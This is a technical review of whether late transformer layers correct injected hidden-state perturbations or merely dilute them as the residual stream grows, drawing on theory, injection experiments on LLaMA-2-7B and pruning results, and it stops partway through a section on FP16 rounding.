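# Perturbation Propagation and Layer Redundancy as Evidence of Late-Layer Stability in Transformers

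## The residual stream and what late-layer contraction would mean

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Some researchers think that the late layers of a trained transformer, roughly the last third, behave like a stable physical system, in that they move a hidden state disturbed partway up the stack back towards the course it would otherwise have followed. To test this, experimenters deliberately change a hidden state, which is called a perturbation, and compare the result with an unchanged run on the same text. Researchers disagree about whether the late layers correct the perturbation at all, or whether a more mundane effect produces the same measurements, such as hidden states growing until the perturbation is small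 relative to them.

### Inside a transformer

The usual description of what happens between a transformer's input and output comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through the layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then transforms each token's vector separately.

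Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the updates from all the blocks below. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Anything added to it stays there until a later block adds its negative. A perturbation is one more term in the sum, so by default it persists to the last layer, and anyone who thinks that late layers remove it needs to explain which blocks subtract it. There were already hints in 2021 that some neurons and attention heads clear out what earlier layers wrote, but they did so to free space in a crowded vector, and this may not extend to errors that an experimenter introduces.

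In the standard design, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hierarchical Residuals* before proposing their own, each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its result to the original. RMSNorm, the common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. Doubling every entry of the vector leaves the copy unchanged, so a block receives the direction of the stream but not its length. This is why Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, prefers to measure changes of direction. The stream's length still matters because adding the same update turns a long vector less than a short one.

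After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

### Depth as time

Write h(l) for the residual stream on entry to layer l, and f_l(h(l)) for the layer update, meaning everything that the layer's two blocks add, with the normalisation tucked inside. Then

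h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

The residual update has the form of a rule that carries a physical system from one moment to the next, with the layer number as time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, identifies it as an Euler step, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. In this analogy, the tokens are particles and attention is the force between them. Because attention couples the tokens, h(l) has to stand for all their vectors together. A perturbation at one token can spread to the vectors of later tokens, and a measurement at the original position alone will miss that spread.

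Language models have a second kind of time, the sequence of tokens they generate. *Chaos in reason* (2026) separates the vertical path of one token through the layers from the horizontal path of the newest token's state as the text grows. The claim about late layers concerns the vertical path. The horizontal path can behave differently because the model feeds each chosen token back in as input. Even if the layers are stable, a small difference that survives to the output may change one token and cause the two texts to diverge.

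The analogy with a physical system has two limits. One is that every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step (the system is non-autonomous). Many familiar stability terms are meant for systems that repeat a single rule. A fixed point, for instance, is a state z* that the rule F leaves unchanged, F(z*) = z*. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses this definition for looped models, which send the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. Looped models can reach such points, a known property that *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) takes as its starting point. In an ordinary transformer, layer 21 would generally change a state that layer 20 would leave unchanged, so there is no fixed state to settle into. At most, a perturbed state can converge to the path of the clean run, which itself changes from layer to layer.

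The other limit is the number of steps, which Farid puts at between 6 and about 100. An attractor is a state or set of states towards which a range of starting states converges, and in the formal definition that *Convolutional Symmetric AutoEncoders* (2026) uses for a global attractor, the distance to it vanishes only as time tends to infinity. A Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of how fast nearby paths separate or converge, is likewise a limit over infinitely many steps. For a network of finite depth, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, replace it with a finite-time version. If a very small difference has length d(0) at the start and d(k) after k layers, its growth rate is

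(1/k) · ln( d(k) / d(0) ).

A difference that shrinks to half its length over ten layers has a rate of ln(0.5)/10, or about −0.07 per layer. The finite-time maximum exponent is the largest such rate over all starting directions, so a negative value means that every very small difference has shrunk. This applies only to those ten layers on that one input. The next ten layers may not halve the difference again, and large perturbations may not shrink. The exponent also depends on how length is measured. A constant factor between two measures of length disappears in the infinite-time limit, because the formula divides it by an ever larger k, but it still affects the exponent after thirty layers.

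Some recent models do not follow this equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading open model whose residual stream consists of several vectors, which a matrix mixes at every layer before the update is added. The designers constrain the matrix so that mixing cannot enlarge a difference, so part of any stability in the model is built in. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the running sum with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with weights computed separately for each token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) reports that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to multi-stream designs. Findings about late layers in single-stream models may not carry over either.

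### The claim in its strongest form

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, which is that the middle and late layers of a trained network map a disturbed state back onto a path close to the original one and are "not passively damping a disturbance". *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) similarly attributes the absorption of single perturbations to the "restoring dynamics of subsequent layers", although the unit of time in its formal model is one generated token, not one layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, also describe self-correcting paths and "attractor-like" behaviour, but they place it in the lower layers, so even researchers who favour the idea disagree about where in the stack it occurs.

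They also differ in what they measure. Take a clean state h and a perturbed state h′ at the same layer. The absolute difference is the length of the vector between them. The relative drift is that length divided by the length of the clean state. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two states, so it does not depend on their lengths. The table gives all three for h = (3, 4) and h′ = (4, 3), before and after a layer adds the same update, (6, 8), to both.

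| Measure | Formula | h = (3, 4), h′ = (4, 3) | After both gain (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | ‖h′ − h‖ | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Relative drift | ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Cosine distance | 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The layer in this example treated the two states identically and corrected nothing, so the gap between them is the same vector as before. Relative drift nevertheless fell to a third of its value, and cosine distance fell to about a ninth. For small angles, cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, so its changes always look larger than those in relative drift. A fall in relative drift that comes only from growth of the clean state can be called dilution.

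Jing and colleagues use relative drift for good reason, since hidden states grow with depth and an absolute error near the top of the stack is hard to compare with one near the bottom. But they score a layer by dividing the relative drift at the end of the network by the relative drift at the point of injection, and count any score below one as absorption. The example would score one third, so it would count as absorption. They also read a falling cosine distance as a sign that the layers actively rotate the state back, but cosine distance falls in the example too. Relative drift and cosine distance therefore cannot rule out dilution without the absolute difference, though this doesn't show that dilution explains their measurements.

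### Four meanings of stability

In the strictest sense, "stable" could mean that differences shrink in absolute length, so the 1.41 in the table would have to fall. This is contraction in plain distance, and it requires the layer updates in the two runs to differ in a way that cancels part of the gap. If the gap stays the same size, the layers are neutrally stable. If the layers contracted every pair of states far enough, a language model would stop working, because two prompts that call for different next words must reach the end of the network with different states. A sensible version of the claim therefore covers only some perturbations, such as small ones or ones in directions that carry no information about the text.

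In a weaker sense, contraction means that differences shrink relative to the state. This still matters in practice because the next block reads a normalised copy of the state, so a difference that is small relative to the state will also be small in the copy. But this shrinkage can occur without any correction.

The idea that displaced states return to their old course requires more than a shrinking gap. If the gap halves and then stays constant, the state has not returned. For anything like an attractor, a whole range of displaced states would have to come back. The idea also depends on which course is meant. Jing and colleagues mean the path of the clean run on the same input, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts hypothesised in 2025 that displaced states would return to the mean trajectory, an average over many texts. A state that drifts towards that average might be losing what was particular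 to its own text, which would be close to the opposite of error correction.

Finally, the claim may be only that the output does not change. The readout alone can produce this stability. If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 6, the likelier token has a probability of 0.998. If a perturbation cuts the gap to 5, the probability is still 0.993. The same shift of one unit, from 0.5 to −0.5, takes the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 and reverses the prediction. Panahi and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised two-class problem. The probabilities are most sensitive exactly on the boundary between the classes and become less sensitive on both sides, while the logits of the same classifier, under the usual cross-entropy training, are equally sensitive everywhere. An activation plateau, where the output stays flat while the hidden state moves and then changes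 abruptly, therefore does not prove that the hidden states have moved closer together.

The implication also fails in the other direction. Kolokolov trained looped models that ran each block exactly twice, then ran them for more passes. The direction of the residual stream converged over these passes, while its length kept growing. The predictions got worse because the stream was converging towards a direction the readout had not been trained on. Cosine distance showed this convergence, but step size relative to the length of the state did not.

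### Why the answer matters

People who change a model's internals rely on some view of how later layers respond to the change. Pruning deletes weights so that a model takes less compute to run, but every deletion introduces an error. If later layers absorb errors from some places better than from others, an engineer can delete more weights in those places. Jing and colleagues have this use in mind. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to shift a model's behaviour, and editing alters weights to change, say, a stored fact. Both of these perturbations are meant to survive the later layers. Interpretability researchers commonly study a component by removing it and watching the output. If later components make up for the loss (self-repair), an important component can seem unimportant. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) lists how perturbations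 are amplified, compressed or redirected through the layers as one of the field's open problems.

When a steering vector has little effect, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is dilution, scaling the vector up in proportion to the size of the hidden state should work. If later layers actually pull the state back, a larger vector may keep failing until it moves the state out of the range of the pull, and the response could then be sudden and hard to control. If only the readout is insensitive, the vector has already changed the hidden state, and the change may affect the output on another prompt where the top two tokens have closer scores.

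Researchers have studied the problem by injecting noise or chosen vectors and tracking the resulting difference through later layers, by interpolating from one real hidden state towards another, and by computing how much each layer stretches or shrinks very small differences. Others move hidden states far from their usual path and track where they go, or delete, swap and reorder whole layers.

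## What the architecture predicts before any experiment

The form of the residual update partly determines what happens to a perturbation, regardless of what the model has learned. The update equations give a condition that a layer must meet to shrink the perturbation, and we can use them to estimate how much dilution to expect if no layer meets it.

### When a residual layer contracts

Suppose a clean state h and a perturbed state h + d enter the same layer. The layer adds f(h) to one and f(h + d) to the other. If d is small, these two updates differ by approximately Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the layer update, the matrix of derivatives that turns a very small change in the input into the resulting change in f. The new difference is therefore d + Jd, and its squared length is

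|d + Jd|² = |d|² + 2dᵀJd + |Jd|².

The last term is never negative, so the difference shrinks only if the middle term is negative and outweighs it. In other words, the layer has to respond to the perturbation with something that points against it, and pointing slightly against it may not be enough. If r is the length of the response divided by the length of d, and φ is the angle between them, the condition is

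cos φ < −r/2.

If a layer's response is one tenth as long as the perturbation d and unrelated to its direction, the two will be almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The difference then grows by about 0.5% per layer, or 13% over 24 layers. To halve the difference over ten layers, each layer would have to remove 6.7% of it, which for a response of this length requires a cosine of about −0.7 with the difference at every layer. The addition h + f(h) does not itself produce such consistent opposition, so it would have to come from the weights.

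That condition concerns one direction. For a layer to contract every small perturbation, the largest singular value of I + J must be below one. Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the unchanged stream, and a singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its principal input directions. If the largest singular value of J is a small number s, all those of I + J lie between 1 − s and 1 + s. A layer with a small J is therefore neutrally stable. It passes every small perturbation on at nearly the same size, which rules out both strong contraction and strong growth.

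### What normalisation does to a perturbation

Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its Jacobian is a product: the derivative of the block's own computation times the derivative of the normalisation. For RMSNorm without its learned factors, Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, writes the second of these as

(√D / |h|) · (I − ĥĥᵀ),

where D is the number of entries in h and ĥ is h scaled to length one. The bracket is a projection. It deletes the part of the perturbation that lies along h itself, called the radial part, and keeps the rest. The fraction in front is one divided by the root mean square of h, so the same perturbation leaves a fainter trace in the copy when the state is long. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the full formula with the learned factors, which cannot restore the radial part.

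In the earlier example, h was (3, 4) and the perturbation was (1, −1). By this formula, the perturbation moves the normalised copy by 0.40. After (6, 8) is added to both runs, it moves the copy by only 0.13, although the gap between the runs in the stream is still 1.41.

*Chaos in reason* interprets the same formula as a "folding" mechanism that counteracts the stretching done by the attention and MLP blocks. This is partly right for the standard pre-norm design, which normalises only the input to each block. Normalisation shrinks the perturbation in the copy each block reads but leaves it at full size in the residual stream. The block then responds more weakly to the perturbation, which reduces correcting and amplifying responses equally.

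Because of the projection, a perturbation d that points along h does not change the normalized copy, so Jd = 0 and the perturbation passes through unaltered. No single pre-norm block can therefore contract every direction. A stack of blocks still could, because updates change the stream's direction, and a perturbation that doesn't change one block's normalized copy may change the next block's.

The original 2017 transformer instead used post-norm, which normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. This rescaling acts on the perturbation, and it shrinks the absolute difference between the perturbed and unperturbed states whenever the block has increased the state's norm. Damping observed in a post-norm model such as BERT may come from this step, so it does not show what a pre-norm model will do.

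### Why the residual stream grows

Adding a perpendicular update to the residual stream always makes it longer. The stream could keep its length only if successive updates consistently pointed partly backward, which *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) considers unlikely in a space of many dimensions. If every update has the same length and an unrelated direction, the stream grows with the square root of depth. Everett finds this pattern in pre-norm networks at initialisation. Because the weights then have the same scale in every layer, the size of J relative to the identity falls as one over the square root of depth, so layer 64 acts on a perturbation half as strongly as layer 16.

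This is the usual argument that late layers approach the identity, and it predicts neutral stability. But it applies to each layer separately, and many small effects can still add up. In Everett's 384-layer pre-norm networks, the blocks' accumulated contribution to the Jacobian reached 2.4 times the size of the identity term.

Trained models need not follow the square-root law. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the stream grows exponentially from layer 5 to layer 41, by about 4.5% per layer. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks grow at a similar rate over much of that range, and so do the attention blocks' weights. Larger weights offset the larger state in the formula for J. A growing stream therefore pushes late layers towards the identity only to the extent that it grows faster than their weights, and finding that extent requires measuring the Jacobians.

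One conjecture about why the stream's length grows exponentially also bears on contraction. A block does not receive that length, so its input doesn't determine how long a vector it must subtract to delete old information. It may therefore be easier for the model to write new information slightly larger and let the old fade in proportion. If so, the model has learned to use dilution. Cancellation must still be possible, since the stream gets shorter in the last two layers of some EleutherAI models.

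### How much dilution to expect

If a state grows 4.5% per layer, it becomes 2.88 times as long over 24 layers. A perturbation that starts at 1% of the state's length and stays the same ends at 0.35% of it. The table compares this case with layers that shrink or enlarge the perturbation. It shows cosine distance as a fraction of its starting value, for a perturbation perpendicular to the state.

| Change in absolute difference per layer | Absolute difference after 24 layers | Relative drift, starting at 1% | Cosine distance, starting at 1 |
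|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | 0.48 times | 0.17% | 0.03 |
| 0% | 1.00 times | 0.35% | 0.12 |
| +2% | 1.61 times | 0.56% | 0.31 |
| +4.5% | 2.88 times | 1.00% | 1.00 |

Only the top row shows contraction in plain distance. In the second row, cosine distance falls by a factor of about eight although the layers leave the difference unchanged. In the third, relative drift drops to nearly half even though every layer makes the difference bigger.

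Dilution isn't automatic, however. In random networks of the kind Everett studies, whose MLPs use the ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero), a calculation with the same formulas puts the system in the bottom row. On average, the response to a small perpendicular perturbation is as large relative to the perturbation as the update is relative to the state, and neither is related in direction to the vector it is added to. The gap between the two runs therefore grows in proportion to the state, and relative drift stays level. If relative drift falls in a trained model, the updates in the two runs must differ by less than they would in these random networks. The updates could be correcting the perturbation, or they could be much the same in both runs.

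### Massive activations

The growth rate for GPT-2 XL leaves out the first token, which behaves very differently. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined hidden states of LLaMA2-7B and found that at most four of the about 40,000 entries in each, counted across all tokens, had extreme values, often several orders of magnitude above the median. These usually sit at the first token. In Mistral-7B they can sit at the first full stop instead, but *House of Cards* (2024) found that they move to the start if the text opens with the beginning-of-sequence marker. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their appearance to the MLP block of one layer, which amplifies the affected token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of the others.

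Massive activations can distort drift measurements that treat all the token vectors in a sequence as one long vector. Suppose a sequence has 20 tokens, each with a vector of length 50, and one of the later tokens carries a perturbation of length 50. The relative drift is 100% for that token and 22% for the whole sequence. If the first token's vector grows to a length of 5,000 in the next layer, the whole-sequence figure drops to 1%, even though the perturbation hasn't changed. If that vector later shrinks back, the figure rises again, which could be mistaken for late amplification. Measuring each token separately, and leaving out the one with the massive activation, avoids both errors.

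The normalisation Jacobian is tiny at the affected token because it is scaled by one over the root mean square, so a moderate perturbation there hardly reaches the blocks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes that this insensitivity is useful in training. Gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, pass backwards through the same Jacobian, so increasing the magnitude of a token's activation can reduce unusually strong gradients there. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) similarly concludes that a large magnitude does almost no harm in the forward pass but has large effects in the backward pass.

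The outliers are hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the start-token outlier formed again inside that channel.

### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, use the growing stream to explain why the deep layers of pre-norm models seem to contribute so little. (Their main evidence for the phenomenon itself is that deleting such layers does little harm.) The derivation starts from the same I + J. It assumes that states and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, that the weights have the same spread in every layer, and that attention is nearly uniform over the tokens. Up to constants, the variance σ² of the stream then follows

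σ²(l+1) = σ²(l) · (1 + 1/σ(l)),

and Sun and colleagues bound its growth between linear and exponential. The Jacobian from the first layer to the last has a norm no larger than the product, over all layers, of

1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ²(l),

where A and B depend on the weights. If the variance grows exponentially, these factors approach one so quickly that the whole product stays below a fixed number M, however deep the model. Sun and colleagues infer that very deep layers act almost as identity maps.

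Every factor in that product is greater than one, so the bound limits how much a perturbation can grow but cannot show that it shrinks. Taken literally, the variance formula adds σ to σ² at each layer, so the variance grows quadratically rather than exponentially, and the bound keeps rising as a power of depth. The variance in GPT-2 XL does grow exponentially, but its weights grow too, so A and B are not constants. Under quadratic growth, the individual factors still tend to one, so the model predicts that each successive layer is closer to the identity, but it does not imply the fixed limit M.

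As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of the normalisation in layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model, this held the variance at about 25, compared with 175 in the final layer of the standard design. It also reduced prediction error, lowering perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a one-billion-parameter model and final loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a seven-billion-parameter model.

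It is less clear whether LayerNorm Scaling works by making deep layers do more, and it may well help for some other reason. The factor 1/√l also multiplies J. With weights of equal scale in every layer, this more than offsets the slower growth of the stream, so the deep layers start training closer to the identity than they would without the scaling. Sun and colleagues report that deleting deep layers does more damage after LayerNorm Scaling, which suggests that training compensates for this. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no improvement in the use of later layers on three diagnostics, and smaller downstream effects from interventions on those layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models kept improving up to 256.

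### Order and chaos at initialisation

The theory is more complete for transformers with random weights, because researchers can average over all possible weights instead of analyzing the details of any one model. Much of this work concerns rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become nearly parallel as depth increases. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) found that the correlation between tokens rises much less sharply with depth under pre-norm than under post-norm.

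Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, include the MLP blocks that earlier theories left out. They start with tokens of equal length, with the same angle between every pair, so the squared length of a token and the dot product of two tokens describe the whole arrangement. They then derive how one layer changes both numbers. Attention averages the tokens, which pulls them together. An MLP with the tanh activation can push them apart if its weights are large enough. In their main example, the behavior changes at a weight scale of about 2. Below that, in what they call the ordered phase, all tokens collapse onto one line. Above it, in the chaotic phase, tokens repel one another and settle at equal angles. Simulations of 16-layer transformers closely match the predictions. Unlike standard models, theirs scale down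 the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past each block, so that token lengths settle instead of continuing to grow.

They define two Lyapunov exponents. The angle exponent is the rate at which nearly parallel tokens converge or separate, and the gradient exponent is the rate at which gradients grow or decay as they pass back through the layers. The gradient exponent is more relevant to late-layer stability, because the Jacobians that carry gradients backwards also carry small perturbations forwards. On average, a small random perturbation grows where gradients explode and shrinks where they vanish.

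The two exponents change sign at different settings, which gives four phases. In one phase, the tokens within each run converge but gradients explode, so a perturbed run would typically move away from its clean counterpart.

Cowsik and colleagues also found that these two numbers, calculated before training, predicted the final test loss, which was lowest when both were zero. In their setting, then, the networks that train best start close to neutral stability. If such a network contracts perturbations after training, the contraction must have developed during training.

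### Tokens that cluster

Some of the strongest theorems about attractors in transformers concern attention alone. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, studies a model in which every layer has the same weights, there is no MLP, every token attends to every other, and each token's vector is rescaled to length one after each step. The main attractor is consensus, in which all tokens point along the principal eigenvector of the value matrix (the matrix that attention applies to the tokens it averages). When attention is uniform, the value matrix is symmetric with a single largest, positive eigenvalue, and the steps are small enough, almost every starting arrangement converges to consensus in that direction or the exact opposite one. Altafini also ran the simplified model with the learned weights of ALBERT, a language model whose layers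 share weights, and the tokens converged as predicted.

An attractor this strong would bring a perturbed run back to the clean run, unless the perturbation pushed it towards the opposite point. But it would also merge runs on unrelated prompts, which a working model has to keep apart. The tokens also reach the attractor only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves that token directions converge exponentially fast under post-norm but only polynomially under pre-norm. The model again has no MLPs and uses simplified weights. In the symmetric pre-norm case, each token's length eventually grows in proportion to depth t, while the cosine distance between any two tokens falls as 1/t². The squared distance between two vectors of length t is 2t² times their cosine distance, so it settles at a constant. The tokens end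 up pointing the same way without getting closer in absolute terms, which is another case of dilution.

Tokens can also settle into separate clusters instead of reaching consensus. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, consider the limit in which the number of tokens and the number of dimensions grow together, and find a continuous family of stable states, ranging from a few large clusters to very many tiny ones. If a small perturbation displaces tokens within a cluster, attention pulls them back together. A larger one can break the cluster into fragments that persist. If a perturbation rotates a whole cluster, the tokens stay together in the new direction and nothing returns them to the old one, so the perturbed run remains as far from the clean run as the rotation put it.

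## Injecting noise and vectors and following the difference

Most of these theorems concern random weights or attention without MLPs, so they cannot establish how a trained model responds to a disturbance. The direct way to find out is to disturb a trained model's activations and measure how the difference changes through later layers.

### The protocol

An injection experiment has four steps.

1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream at every layer. This is the clean run.
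2. Run it again on the same text, and add a vector to the stream at one chosen layer.
3. Let the remaining layers work as usual, and store their states too.
4. At each later layer, subtract the clean state from the perturbed one and measure the result.

The two runs are identical up to the injection, so any later difference comes from the added vector or from rounding. The method needs no derivatives and works for perturbations of any size. But the experimenter has to choose the size, the direction, which tokens to perturb and how to measure length, and each choice can change the result.

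Jing and colleagues scale their noise to the length of the state at the injection layer, while Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, use the same set of lengths at every layer. Because the residual stream's length grows with depth, their late injections are already weaker relative to the state when they are added.

The usual neutral direction is Gaussian noise, a vector whose entries are each drawn at random from a bell curve. In thousands of dimensions, such a vector is almost perpendicular to the state and to any particular direction the model uses. By contrast, later blocks probably have weights that respond to a vector that stands for a concept. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, multiplies one token's input vector by a number slightly below one. This perturbation lies along the state itself, so normalisation hides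 it from the first block.

Jing and colleagues perturb every token at once, Hahami and colleagues perturb the tokens of one sentence, and Luick perturbs a single token. When every token carries noise, the difference at one position in later layers combines the effect of that token's own noise with the effect of noise that attention brings in from other tokens.

Jing and colleagues measure length with the Frobenius norm, which pools all tokens, so a massive activation in one token can distort their drift figures. It can also make the injected noise larger, relative to ordinary tokens, than its nominal percentage. Suppose a text has 2,048 tokens, the first with a vector of length 2,000 and the rest with vectors of length 10. Noise of 1% of the total length, spread evenly across the tokens, is then about 4.5% of the length of each ordinary token.

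### Absorption in LLaMA-2-7B

Jing and colleagues run their main experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. They add Gaussian noise with a relative size of 0.01, chosen to match the error from pruning a layer, and track the relative drift to the top of the network. Each layer's score is the drift ratio r, the final relative drift divided by the initial relative drift, averaged over a small set of texts.

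Noise injected at an early layer usually grows, with r above one, while noise injected at a middle or late layer usually fades, with relative drift falling at each layer. Several other models show the same broad pattern, though the strength of the effect varies both between models and within them. Middle layers only a few positions apart can have substantially different ratios.

When the noise is a hundred times smaller, at a relative size of 0.0001, relative drift grows with depth from every injection layer that Jing and colleagues show (1, 12 and 24), including those where larger noise faded. They conclude that the model absorbs only large perturbations. They argue that very small ones stay in a regime where each layer's effect matches its Jacobian, and the Jacobians amplify them.

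They then use the drift ratio to adjust pruning. Methods such as OWL and AlphaPruning set the number of weights to delete from each layer using only that layer's properties. The adjustment takes the logarithm of each layer's drift ratio, caps it at a factor of three in either direction, and shifts deletions from layers with high ratios to layers with low ones, keeping the total number of deletions the same.

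The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, for LLaMA-2-7B after pruning with the Wanda method. The unpruned model scores 5.12. In the last column, a random correction replaces the one based on drift.

| Base method and share deleted | Base | With drift correction | With random correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL, 60% | 9.18 | 9.02 | 9.17 |
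| OWL, 70% | 30.55 | 23.19 | 36.72 |
| AlphaPruning, 60% | 9.81 | 9.18 | 9.90 |
| AlphaPruning, 70% | 31.76 | 29.98 | 32.96 |

Across seven models, two base methods and two pruning procedures, the correction lowered perplexity in 25 of 28 comparisons at 70% deletion. All three exceptions were in LLaMA-2-13B, and in one of them average accuracy on seven other tasks also dropped, from 47.4% to 39.2%. Jing and colleagues chose the correction's strength by perplexity on WikiText-2, the measure they also report, but they chose the random correction's strength the same way.

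The drift ratio is therefore somewhat useful for predicting where a model tolerates deletions. The gains don't show why it tolerates them, because an error that fades by dilution does as little harm as one that later layers correct. A simpler rule called ATP deletes steadily more from each successive layer, without using absorption. It reached a perplexity of 22.00 in the LLaMA-2-7B test at 70%, better than either corrected method, so much of the benefit may come simply from deleting less from the early layers.

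### How much dilution can explain

If the later layers left the noise at its original length, r would equal the length of the clean state at the injection layer divided by its length at the last layer. For an injection 16 layers before the end, this is 0.49 at GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer. In a model with this growth rate, an r of 0.5 would mean that the layers had corrected almost nothing, and an r of 0.8 would mean that the noise had become about 60% longer. Multiplying each relative drift by the length of the clean state at that layer, which the experiment already measures, would show which applies to LLaMA-2-7B.

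The falling cosine distance adds almost no independent evidence. For a small difference perpendicular to the state, cosine distance is half the square of relative drift. A drift of 1% gives 0.00005, and a drift of 0.5% gives a quarter of that. As long as the difference stays roughly perpendicular, as random noise does at the start, the two measures record the same fact, and a fall in one guarantees a fall in the other. (At a drift of 0.01%, cosine distance would be 0.000000005. A calculation in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish that from zero when it subtracts the cosine from one.)

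Still, dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because relative drift grows after early injections and dilution cannot make it grow. Dilution also predicts nearly equal ratios for neighbouring layers, since the stream's norm usually grows by only a few percent between them. The uneven ratios in the middle of the network suggest that individual layers enlarge or shrink the noise by different amounts. Some layers could be correcting the noise, or others could be amplifying it on top of a general dilution.

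### Does the response depend on size?

The reversal between 0.01 and 0.0001 is the strongest evidence for active correction, because only a nonlinear process could produce it. In a linear process, doubling the perturbation would double the difference at every later layer, so the drift ratio would be the same at both sizes. Dilution would also give the same ratio, because it divides large and small perturbations by the same number.

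Jing and colleagues propose that large noise engages three nonlinear parts of the network, which move the state back towards the kinds of states that occurred in training. These parts are normalisation, the softmax in attention, and the MLP activation functions, which can saturate.

Normalisation is unlikely to be the source of nonlinearity at this size. A perpendicular perturbation of 1% lengthens the state by only 0.005%, and one of 4.5% lengthens it by 0.1%, so the divisor barely changes and the operation is almost exactly linear. Softmax is a more plausible source because it exponentiates the attention scores, so a modest relative change in a large score can move a lot of attention from one token to another.

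Two other experiments found no such change of regime. One, by Luick in 2024, predates the work on absorption and had a different purpose, to trace how models copy. Each input was 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. A model can predict the second half by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it, a behaviour called induction. Luick shrank one token's input vector by a fraction ε and recorded the change at every other token and every depth. Luick calls the results response matrices, where row i, column j holds the effect of disturbing token i on token j. One matrix records the length of the difference, another the cosine distance, and a third the cosine between the difference and the clean state.

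At every depth of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, the length of the difference was proportional to ε for values below about 0.1, and the cosine distance was proportional to ε². GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same proportionality at the last layer for ε from 0.0005 to 0.05. *Chaos in reason* describes a similar test with small random changes to the input of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the resulting difference was proportional to the initial one raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which is consistent with direct proportionality.

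These findings are evidence against a reversal, but they don't refute it, because they concern other models and perturbations at the input, and Luick disturbed only one token along one direction. If LLaMA-2-7B also responded proportionally to changes between 0.05% and 5% of a token's length, its drift ratio would be constant over that range, and the reversal would have to occur below it.

Luick's measurements also show a difference that grows in late layers. At the tokens where Gemma-2-2B prepares to copy, both the length of the difference and the cosine distance increased gradually through the model, so dilution was too weak to hide the growth. Attention caused jumps in layers 6 and 22, and the MLP blocks caused a sharp rise in length in the last two layers. However, this growth occurred at tokens to which attention had carried a signal that the model needs for its prediction. Late layers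 could amplify this kind of information and still damp random noise.

### Rounding error

Jing and colleagues report using FP16, or half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. Over most of the range, neighbouring FP16 numbers differ by 0.05% to 0.1% of their value. If a typical entry of the hidden state is 1, noise with a relative size of 0.0001 changes it by about 0.0001. The FP16 numbers on either side of 1 are 0.9995 and 1.001, so the sum rounds back to 1. The noise changes only the smaller entries, where FP16 numbers lie closer together.

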